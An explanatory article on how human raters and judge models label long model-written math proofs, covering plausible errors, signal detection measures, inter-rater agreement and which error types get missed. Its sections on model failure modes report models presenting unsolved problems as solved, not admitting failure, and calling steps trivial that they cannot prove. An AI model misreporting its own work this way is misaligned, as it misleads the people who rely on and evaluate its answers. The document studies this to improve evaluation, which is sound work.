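# Detecting plausible but wrong reasoning when labelling long model outputs

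## What raters are asked to judge and how their mistakes are counted

Labelling a model output means reading what a language model has written and recording whether it is right. Developers and researchers use the labels to compare and train models. A rater is a person who does this work, and a judge model is a language model that does it. If the output is a single number, the rater can check it against an answer key in seconds. If it is a long argument, such as a mathematical proof, the rater has to follow the reasoning, and one wrong step may read as smoothly as the correct ones around it. A plausible error is a mistake that a competent reader misses at normal reading speed.

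### A proof that fails at one step

The primes 5, 13 and 17 all leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Here is an argument that there are infinitely many such primes:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many, and list them all as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
2. Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4.
3. Then a leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
4. Any number with remainder 1 has at least one prime factor with remainder 1.
5. But no prime on the list divides a, because each of them divides the product and none of them divides 4.
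6. So a has no prime factor with remainder 1, which contradicts step 4. The list cannot be complete.

A hurried reader recognises the pattern of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and checks the steps that look difficult. Steps 3 and 5 are correct. In step 3, multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 gives another such number, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. Step 4 is false, because 21 leaves remainder 1 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The construction in step 2 has the same problem. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 9, which is 3 × 3.

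Step 4 sounds right partly because it resembles a true claim, that a number with remainder 3 must have a prime factor with remainder 3. The conclusion is also true, since other proofs establish that there are infinitely many primes with remainder 1, so a rater can't detect the error from the conclusion. This makes the example harder than the well-known joke proof that all horses are the same colour, where everyone knows the conclusion is false and so looks for the gap. That proof uses induction. It assumes that any n horses match, then takes n + 1 horses and leaves out first one and then another. The two resulting groups of n overlap, so all the horses must match. This step fails for two horses, because each group then contains only one horse and the groups do not overlap.

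The mistake about primes is a fatal error, meaning it invalidates the whole argument, whereas an arithmetic slip might need only a local repair. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock showed a version of this proof to 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians. Eight undergraduates and no mathematicians accepted it. The two groups spent about the same time on the study's six proofs, so reading time does not obviously explain the gap. Drawing on earlier work, Inglis and Alcock split the checking of a line into three tasks: noticing that it needs a justification, working out which justification the author left unstated, and deciding whether that justification holds. A reader who takes step 4 for a standard fact fails at the first task and so never attempts the other two.

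### Who labels, and what a label covers

Raters of harder proofs need training close to that of people who could write them. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 raters who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students, or had reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. In four weeks they labelled 5,062 proofs, written by six language models for 1,010 problems. For each proof, the rater chose "correct" or "incorrect" and wrote a short justification, with the option to abstain. To keep the raters from being too strict, written guidelines set out which omissions and how many small mistakes a correct proof could contain. The raters judged 43% of the proofs correct. Of more than 1,700 wrong solutions, only 114 contained an admission that the model could not solve the problem, so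 these admissions were little help in sorting the proofs.

Dekoninck and colleagues used the labels to compare the six models and to train a small judge model. Much of the demand for labels comes from training judge models, because one that matches good raters can grade far more proofs than they can.

Labels vary in what they cover. An outcome label is a verdict on the final answer alone. It needs only an answer key, and a program can often assign it. A step label is a verdict on each step of the reasoning, or on where the reasoning first fails. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, asked raters with doctoral-level mathematics to identify the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, or to state that there was none. In one example, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°,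 then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The raters marked that step and ignored what came after it. They stopped at the earliest error because later steps may follow valid rules from a false starting point, and it is debatable whether to call such steps right or wrong.

Outcome labels and step labels often disagree on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions from 2024 open models that reached the correct final answer. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The gap narrowed for only some stronger models. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as the right answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. If a problem asks only for a proof, there is no final answer to compare,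 so the rater's single verdict has to cover the whole argument.

### How a label becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score outputs or, more often, choose the better of two. Developers fit a separate reward model to these choices so that it gives higher scores to the outputs raters preferred. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes new outputs. The reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Raters don't see most of these new outputs. If they tended to approve a certain kind of bad argument, the reward model can reproduce that tendency across all of the new outputs.

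Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the usual arrangement. The policy writes a group of responses to one problem and the checker gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then measures each response against its group:

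Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the checker accepts two responses out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets a value of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Training makes the accepted responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every value is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

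Some checkers compare the final answer with a key, some run a program against tests, and some are judge models. People still supply labels. They write the answer keys, and Dekoninck and colleagues used the human verdicts on proofs as rewards for their judge model. Someone also has to decide what the reward is for. Gupta and Joshi point out that approving a right answer reached through flawed steps is a mistake if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is right answers.

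### Two kinds of mistake and two measures

A false acceptance is a wrong output labelled "correct", and a false rejection is a correct output labelled "wrong". Checkers differ in how often they make each mistake. One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi compared two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

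Neither rate alone shows how good a rater is. Someone who accepts everything never rejects a correct proof. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates into one measure of skill and one of leniency. Let H be the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

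d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. It turns a proportion into the value that has that proportion of the area under the bell curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.20) is about −0.84.

The formulas are based on the idea that each proof gives the rater an impression of how sound it is. Correct proofs make a better impression on average than wrong ones, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the rater cannot tell correct proofs from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the cut-off above which the rater accepts a proof, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A rater with a negative c accepts proofs readily, while one with a positive c wants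 more evidence.

If a rater accepts 95% of correct proofs (H) and 20% of wrong ones (F), d′ is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, and c is −½(1.645 − 0.842), or about −0.40. If the rater then becomes more lenient, so that c falls by 0.4 while d′ stays the same, the new rates follow from z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. H rises to about 0.98 and F to about 0.33. The rater now accepts about a third of the wrong proofs, despite being as able as before to tell them from correct ones.

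The harm this does depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct. The table shows both sets of rates applied to 100 proofs, of which 43 are correct, the proportion that Dekoninck and colleagues found.

| | c = −0.40 | c = −0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted, out of 43 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| Wrong proofs accepted, out of 57 | 11.4 | 18.8 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are wrong | 22% | 31% |
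| Share of all verdicts that are right | 86% | 80% |

The rater catches four in five wrong proofs, but even before the shift to harder problems, about 22% of the proofs labelled "correct" are wrong. With the same rater, this share rises on harder problems because fewer of the proofs are correct. If only 10 proofs in 100 are correct, the rater accepts an average of 9.5 correct proofs and 18 wrong ones, so about 65% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

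Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can stay almost the same when a rater starts accepting more wrong proofs. With 80 correct proofs in 100, the shift from c = −0.40 to c = −0.80 lowers accuracy only from 92.0% to 91.8%, because the extra correct proofs the rater accepts almost make up for the extra wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a shift of this size in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 judge models questions about images, not mathematics, and added a plausible explanation to some of the answers. The explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average and did not clearly change average d′. The judge models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, while their overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

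The criterion can also shift toward rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five judge models review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied the detail of the account of checking that came with each one. With the most detailed accounts, the judge models still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always in view, which made the errors easier to catch than a false step in a proof. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the "yes" response, so a negative c in their paper means a bias toward rejection, the reverse of the convention above.

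Loss of skill and increased leniency need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change of criterion, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain how to separate the two causes in studies of attention, and the method also applies to labelling. When a rater starts to miss more wrong proofs, a rise in rejections of correct proofs suggests a loss of discriminability, while a drop suggests a more lenient criterion. A test set therefore needs enough correct outputs as well as enough wrong ones. If a rater hardly ever rejected correct proofs to begin with, that rate cannot fall noticeably, and the two causes look alike.

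The formulas also assume that the impressions from correct and wrong outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. If they do not, d′ changes with the criterion even when the rater's skill stays constant. This assumption can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, the formulas cannot give a finite result because z is infinite. This happens with the rule-based checker on MATH-500, which made no false acceptances. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs, separately for correct and wrong outputs, before calculating the rates.

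These measures can be no more accurate than the verdicts used as ground truth. Those verdicts come from the answer key for a numerical problem and from other expert readers for a long proof. In the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed on about nine proofs in ten.

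## How experts grade a long proof and how often they disagree

Two experts who give a proof the same verdict may both be right or may both have missed the same error. How strongly their agreement supports the verdict depends on how they worked and what they counted as an error.

### The Open Proof Corpus from recruitment to label

Dekoninck and colleagues contacted each of their 13 raters personally. One experienced rater, also an author of the paper, coordinated the others and answered their questions, and another author ran the grading website. The team wanted problems that models would solve about half the time. Models solved about 65% of the problems from national competitions, so the team added harder ones from international competitions. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level. The rest come from undergraduate competitions, and only raters with a suitable background graded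 those.

Four experienced raters first graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, and a second rater also graded about 35% of them. The coordinator encouraged the raters to ask about even small ambiguities, and the team then rewrote the instructions to resolve them.

The website showed raters the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof without the name of the model that wrote it. After several hundred proofs, the team added a machine-written list of possible issues. Raters gave a verdict and a justification, and could highlight the sentences their verdict was based on. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

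The instructions set the pass mark at 5 points out of 7, on the scale that olympiads use. A small computational mistake that is easy to fix costs one point. So does an overlooked special case that is easy to settle, or a skipped step that follows with little work. A proof with one or two such faults could still count as correct. Raters had to mark a proof "incorrect" if it did any of the following:

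- called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious
- left out long algebraic computations, even if it outlined the method
- generalised from a pattern without proving the properties it relied on
- cited a theorem that a quick online search could not find

The rule about trivial steps is deliberately harsh. If a model called a step trivial, raters were to assume it could not prove that step, because the prompt prohibited skipping steps.

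A second rater graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed with the first on 90.4% of them. The coordinator reviewed the disagreements to find out whether a rater had misunderstood the instructions, the instructions were ambiguous, or someone had missed an error. Most of the disagreements came from missed errors, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The coordinator also discussed discrepancies with any rater who had many of them.

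### What an agreement rate of 90.4% implies

Dekoninck and colleagues infer from this agreement rate that each rater gives a wrong verdict on about 5% of proofs. Let p be that error rate, and assume that one rater's mistakes are independent of the other's. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p²:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

Multiplying out gives 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0. The smaller solution is p = (1 − √0.808)/2, or about 0.051. The larger solution, 0.949, would mean that raters are nearly always wrong. The agreement rate has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, which puts p between about 3.6% and 6.5%.

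Most of this estimate holds even if the raters' errors are not independent. If a proof is either right or wrong and two raters disagree about it, exactly one of them is mistaken, so disagreement on 9.6% of proofs means that at least 4.8% of the labels are wrong. The remaining quarter of a percentage point comes entirely from assuming independence, which puts the share of proofs that both raters get wrong at p², or about one in 390 at p = 0.051.

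The assumption is doubtful because some errors are much harder to spot than others, so several raters will tend to miss errors in the same proofs. The two raters also worked from the same instructions and official solution, and usually from the same list of possible issues. If that list left out an error, both may have been less likely to look for it.

Suppose that 57% of proofs are wrong, the same share that the raters rejected, and that one in ten of these wrong proofs fools every rater. Then all the raters mislabel 5.7% of proofs without any disagreement. Adding the 4.8% of labels that are wrong because of disagreements brings the total to about 10.5%. This is about twice the reported rate, although the raters still agree on 90.4% of proofs.

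Most of the wrong labels are probably false acceptances, since most disagreements came from missed errors. If all the wrong labels are false acceptances, raters accept about 8% of wrong proofs (4.8 out of 57) assuming no shared mistakes, and about 18% (10.5 out of 57) under the one-in-ten assumption. In the second case, about one in five proofs labelled "correct" is wrong.

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, because mistakes that experts share normally go undetected. Zheng and colleagues could detect some because they had an answer key. In fewer than 1% of cases, their experts agreed that a solution contained no error although its final answer did not match the key. But the experts could see the correct answer while they worked, so a wrong one was easy to notice. Problems that ask only for a proof have no final answer to check against a key.

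### How the annotation rules change the label

Some teams give each proof a single verdict, while others use rules that can give the same text a different label. One example, from a dataset of 888 labelled proofs, appears in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It is a model's attempt to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Experts found two errors in the proof, which has ten steps numbered from 0.

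Step 5 calculates how sharply the shortest curve bends at each point. It defines a direction pointing to the right of the curve but uses a formula meant for the direction pointing to the left, so the result has the wrong sign. The error does little harm, because the argument depends only on the bending being the same everywhere.

Step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest curve because a shortest curve must bend equally everywhere, and a circle is the only closed curve that does. But the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would make 1 the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square and so can't be the largest, which leaves only 1.

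Zheng and colleagues label the earliest error. Their definition of an error includes the wrong use of a formula, so the label is step 5 and does not record the fatal error in step 9.

Kong and colleagues rejected this rule because models often make minor slips before the mistake that ruins the proof. Their experts, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, read the whole argument and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or an added justification. Fatal errors include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient, as in step 9. The experts noted the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. If they could not decide how serious an error was, they flagged the case for discussion.

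In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had raters label every step and count it as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. Many school exams instead give credit for correct working that starts from a wrong result. Raters also had to reject a step that used a lemma without stating and applying it properly. Counting steps that rely on a mistake as wrong settles how to label the steps after an error, but it makes the number of wrong steps hard to interpret. Raters marked 780 of 1,860 steps as wrong, and a single early mistake may account for many of them. The share of correct steps is also a poor guide to how many whole solutions are correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

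Scores can record partial progress. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts scored 435 solutions from 0 to 7, using a separate marking scheme for each problem. The scheme for one problem about polynomials gives one point for reducing it to a simpler case and two points for each of three later stages. A flawed proof of the main lemma limits the score to 5, and a minor gap costs one point.

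A language model wrote these grading schemes from the official solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. They complained that several schemes gave credit for merely stating a lemma and that most followed the official solution too closely. When scoring, the experts used the schemes as guides and gave credit for other valid methods.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the proof about the circle. The last column shows what the result would be if someone added the missing proof that a shortest curve exists, leaving only the slip in step 5.

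| Rule | Proof as written | Proof with only the slip left |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error | Step 5 | Step 5 |
| Every step, strictly | Steps 5 and 9 wrong, and any step that relies on step 5 | Step 5 wrong, and any step that relies on it |
| Fatal and recoverable errors | Recoverable error in step 5, fatal error in step 9 | Recoverable error in step 5 |
| One verdict, pass mark 5 out of 7 | Incorrect | Correct |
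| Score from 0 to 7 | Partial credit, depending on the scheme | 6, if a minor slip costs one point |

The first rule gives both versions the same label, although one fails and the other needs only a changed sign. The rule with a pass mark separates them clearly. Kong and colleagues also separate them in their detailed labels, but they call a proof fully correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so the repaired proof still fails. The share of correct proofs in one dataset therefore cannot be compared directly with the share in another, even if the raters are equally skilled.

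An average score can also hide fatal errors. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) graded university-level proofs on a six-level scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and set the pass mark at 0.9 to separate sound proofs from near misses. Many of the analysis proofs were well organised and plausible but contained a subtle fatal gap, and these typically received 0.75. Models could therefore average about 0.88 in analysis while a smaller share of their proofs passed.

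Raters still apply their own standards when given written rules. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to allow unstated steps that a specialist would find trivial. In complex analysis, the experts readily accepted such steps in routine calculations. Elsewhere they often took 0.5 to 0.75 off the score when a model used an advanced theorem in place of the central derivation, even though they were not using the stricter rubric that penalised this.

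### Agreement on harder and more detailed questions

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, who each marked a wrong step or found no error. If the three disagreed, the team added a fourth expert, and a fifth if needed, until three labels matched. The table gives the share of solutions on which the first three agreed. The figures date from 2024, and the solutions came from open models of that time.

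| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder, and it is much lower for solutions with errors than for correct ones. Part of that gap arises because experts count as agreeing only if they mark the same step. In the proof about the circle, one expert might mark step 5, while another dismisses that slip and marks step 9. Both have rejected the proof, but their labels count as a disagreement. The experts therefore disagreed about whether a solution was right less often than the column for solutions with errors suggests.

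The table also leaves out the hardest cases. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, but only about 46% of all solutions. In the column for solutions without errors, any solution with an error that nobody noticed would also appear as a case of full agreement.

Comparing these figures with the 90.4% from Dekoninck and colleagues requires allowing for the number of raters, because three raters all agree less often than two do. When three raters give yes-or-no verdicts and split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. If every pair agrees 90.4% of the time, all three agree on about 85.6% of proofs, which is close to the figure for error-free solutions in OlympiadBench.

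Some agreement happens by chance. Two raters who each accepted 43% of proofs at random would agree on 0.43² + 0.57², or about 51%, of them. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, puts agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Agreement of 90.4% gives a kappa of about 0.80.

Agreement was far lower when experts had to say what was wrong with research-level proofs. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several graders independently assessed answers to 18 questions in eight yes-or-no categories, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Two graders who answered at random, but said yes at the same rate as each other, would agree at least half the time, so kappa for the question about logic is at most about 0.33.

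Some of these disagreements had a different cause from those in the Open Proof Corpus. The model had cited a real result that applied to the problem, but the second grader did not know the result and wrongly rejected the answer. In Inglis and Alcock's terms for checking a line, the grader saw that the step needed a justification but could not judge the one given. Each question's main grader specialized in its subject and was less likely to make this mistake.

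Teachers disagree about students' proofs too. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave a solution the same quality rating 86.67% of the time. Graders can also find the same mistake but disagree about how serious it is. When a language model's grade differed from the assistants', the model had often found a real mistake but deducted more for it, because the line between a major and a minor error is partly subjective. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded the same 65 answers, and their grades correlated no more closely with each other than with those of the best language models. When experts differ this much, we can't use their grades to determine which of two good judge models is better.

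In the study by Ma and colleagues, experts scored solutions from 0 to 7, and 41% of the solutions went to more than one expert. The scores for those solutions were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is a looser test than matching verdicts, because a 4 and a 5 count as agreement even though they fall on opposite sides of the pass mark in the Open Proof Corpus.

When two scores differed by more than a point, the experts discussed them. They had to agree on whether the solution was incorrect (0), partial (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7). In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts separately graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then reviewed their disagreements together and settled on one score for each solution. Gonzalez and colleagues brought in a third expert when the first two disagreed.

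When two experts disagree about a proof, having them discuss it keeps difficult proofs in the dataset. Discarding those proofs makes the dataset easier than the work it is meant to represent. But if experts discuss only the proofs they disagree on, nobody rechecks a proof that fooled them both.

### Time and qualifications

More detailed labels take much longer. Pandit and colleagues report more than 500 hours of work on 200 solutions, or at least two and a half hours per solution and about 16 minutes per step. This total includes checking. After the first labelling, each solution went through three rounds of review, and the researchers also made spot checks. Most of the raters they hired through a company called Turing had an advanced graduate education in mathematics.

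Gonzalez and colleagues had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs. The grading took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof, including both experts' time when a second was available. Each expert had at least taken doctoral-level courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and they graded only problems from fields in which they had published.

Dekoninck and colleagues designed their grading process to be faster because they could not expect raters to spend hours on each problem. Thirteen people gave roughly 5,570 verdicts in four weeks, including second readings, an average of about 21 per person per working day.

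Raters with advanced degrees can still be slow and unsure when grading olympiad problems. Zheng and colleagues required their experts to complete a tutorial and pass a test before they started. The experts only had to find errors, not solve the problems, but they still hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which made labelling slower and less reliable. The team then gave them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking the model's own steps one by one.

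## Which kinds of error raters catch and which they miss

How easily a rater notices an error depends largely on what they have to do to find it. Raters can find some errors by comparing two lines of a proof. To find others, they have to look something up or work out what the proof should have contained.

### What it takes to notice each kind of error

Contradictions within an output are the simplest errors to check, because all the evidence is in the text. Dekoninck and colleagues give an example from a proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proof correctly states that triangle PBD has PB = PD and base BD, which makes the angles at B and D equal, but then treats the angles at P and D as the equal pair.

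A wrong step can also conflict with earlier lines less obviously. For three positive numbers whose product is 1, DeepSeek's R1 showed that a quantity X is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the numbers' cube roots. It then showed that S is at least 3 and concluded that X is at least 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so S being at least 3 means only that 3 − S/3 is at most 2. The conclusion happens to be true, so the reader has to follow the direction of the inequality to find the error.

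An invented fact may fit everything else in the proof, so the reader has to check it against an outside source. For example, a proof might cite a plausible but false theorem that every continuous function has a derivative at some point. Mathematicians have known counterexamples since the nineteenth century. A citation can also be real but irrelevant. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, each time at a point where it seemed stuck. G8 is a geometry problem, but one of these solutions was to a problem about contestants moving up a queue.

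To catch a proof that applies a real theorem where its conditions don't hold, a reader must look up the theorem and check those conditions. For example, x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive x, because the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. A proof that uses this for every nonzero x fails at x = −1, where the sum is −2. Ma and colleagues describe a proof by o3 that relied on an inequality outside the range where it holds. A judge model gave the proof 7 out of 7 without reference material, but found the flaw and gave it 1 when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

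Generalising from small cases is harder to spot if the reader checks only the cases in the text, since these may all be correct. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41². xAI's Grok 3 Mini was asked to prove a result for every acute-angled triangle. It considered an equilateral triangle, tried an example with specific coordinates and attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding. It then wrote that the result was true in general.

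To catch an omitted case, a rater has to notice something the text never mentions. For example, someone solving x² = 3x might divide both sides by x and get x = 3, which misses the solution x = 0. An unjustified step is similar, but the missing part is a reason.

Finally, a proof may establish an easier statement than the one asked. Suppose the task is to show that the sums 1, 1 + 1/4, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on all stay below one fixed number. A proof might bound the nth sum by n, because the sum has n terms, none greater than 1. That bound is correct, but it grows with n, so it isn't a fixed number. A reader can catch the error only by comparing what the proof established with the original problem.

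### Which errors turn up in real proofs

Early catalogues of errors in model-written proofs include most of these kinds. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to analyse solutions that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 wrote for olympiad-level problems. They found five recurring faults: proof by example, methods proposed without verification, invented facts, circular reasoning and calculation mistakes. They described the arguments in wrong solutions as typically "blatantly inaccurate", so many of these errors may have been easy for experts to catch.

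Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, graded language models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The most common fault was flawed logic, often steps without justification. The models also treated crucial steps as trivial, which OpenAI's o3-mini did often. They almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

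Later models behaved similarly on harder questions. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) discusses First Proof, a test in which mathematicians posed research questions to systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro. The systems failed on nearly all the questions but did not report being unable to answer.

In the Open Proof Corpus, a model listed possible issues in proofs, and its instructions named six kinds of problem. Four are omissions, where the proof leaves out the general case, the reason for a "trivial" step, part of a computation, or an edge case. The other two are citing obscure results and giving a wrong final answer. These categories reflect what the designers expected to find and don't measure how often each problem occurred.

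Catalogues like these can't show which errors raters miss, because they include only the errors that somebody caught. To measure misses, researchers need texts in which they already know where the errors are.

### Detection rates for planted errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in model-written explanations of moral judgements about images. Each explanation came with an image, a short description and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. After checking that the original explanations were sound, the team altered some of them in one of three ways:

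- For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- For an invention, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

The study recruited 800 participants through a crowd-work website. Each read one explanation and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the percentages with "no error" counted as acceptance. Since each person judged only one text, d′ here describes the whole group.

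| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

Participants distinguished texts with omissions from clean texts about half as well as they distinguished texts with contradictions. A difference in leniency can't easily explain this, because each person was randomly assigned a text. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of clean texts did, with average ratings of 4.08 and 4.21 out of 7.

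Some of the reported errors were probably disagreements with the verdict. Half of the explanations reached a verdict that contradicted the source dataset's label. For clean explanations, a wrong verdict raised the share of participants who reported an error from 4% to 27%. For explanations with an omission, it raised the share from 31% to 48%, a smaller increase. A wrong verdict therefore made readers more suspicious, but not clearly better at detecting the omission.

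These percentages are weak evidence of how many errors a mathematician would miss in a proof. The participants were crowd workers, not specialists, and their median time for the whole task was 6.8 minutes. Moral questions lack the settled answers that mathematics has, and the dataset's labels record what its annotators agreed on. A reader may reasonably think a missing moral premise is too obvious to state, whereas a rater can test a gap in a proof by trying to fill it. Each altered text also contained a single planted error, while real outputs often mix several. The order of the results is more likely to carry over than the percentages, because omissions are hard to see for reasons that also apply to proofs.

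### Why omissions are common and hard to see

Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in unedited explanations by six models. Omissions were the most common kind for every model, at roughly 56–68%. The paper gives these figures as shares of all the explanations, but they are probably shares of the errors, because a separate check found errors of any kind in only 23% of the explanations GPT-5.2 wrote.

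Suppose 62 of every 100 flawed explanations contain an omission and the other 38 contain a contradiction or an invention. At the detection rates above, readers would miss about 38 of the omissions and 12 of the other errors. Omissions would make up about three quarters of the missed errors.

This estimate depends on GPT-5.2's labels. In a separate test, the prompt used to produce them raised false alarms on 20% of clean texts, so some of the omissions counted may not be real. Human annotators reviewed a sample and reached 92% agreement, which makes the ranking more credible than the exact shares.

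Omissions are hard to see because every statement on the page can be true. Suppose a model solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x and gets x = 3. The division is valid whenever x is not zero, and 3 is a solution. Rereading the lines won't reveal the missing solution, x = 0. To find it, a rater has to ask when the division could fail, or solve the equation independently and compare the results.

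A missing step is also a weak warning sign, because sound proofs leave out steps too. Readers routinely fill these gaps, often without noticing. Park and colleagues suggest that when people think a missing premise is too obvious to mention, they accept the argument without asking whether the premise is justified. Experts may be especially prone to this when reading proofs, since they can repair a gap easily and may not notice that the author left it open. Under the Open Proof Corpus rules, raters should assume that a model cannot prove a step it calls trivial, which guards against such unnoticed repairs.

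Telling raters what to look for can help, at least when the rater is a judge model. Park and colleagues tested three prompts on texts with planted errors. In the first, they asked the judge model only whether there was an error. In the second, they defined the three kinds of error, and in the third, they also told the model to check for a missing premise.

| Prompt | Omissions detected | False alarms on clean texts | d′ for omissions |
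|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| With definitions | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| With instruction to look for omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

The definitions made the judge model much better at distinguishing texts with omissions from clean ones. The added instruction mostly made it more likely to report an error, and its detection of contradictions fell from 98% to 82%. The study did not test whether definitions help human readers in the same way.

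Repeating the check helped less than expected. In another test, a judge model detected every contradiction in all five of its attempts, but more than half of the omissions were not detected in any of them.

An elaborate method can make a gap even harder to notice. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions that their judge model, ProofGrader, had scored very differently from the experts. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro built a detailed argument around a "height function" but never checked that the paths in its construction did not cross, which the proof required. ProofGrader tended to reward such arguments for their structure and technical vocabulary without checking the conditions they depended on.

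ProofGrader also treated some fatal errors as missing details. One R1 proof depended entirely on the claim that a certain expression was never negative, which simple counterexamples disprove. ProofGrader tended to treat this sort of false claim as true but unjustified, and gave partial credit.

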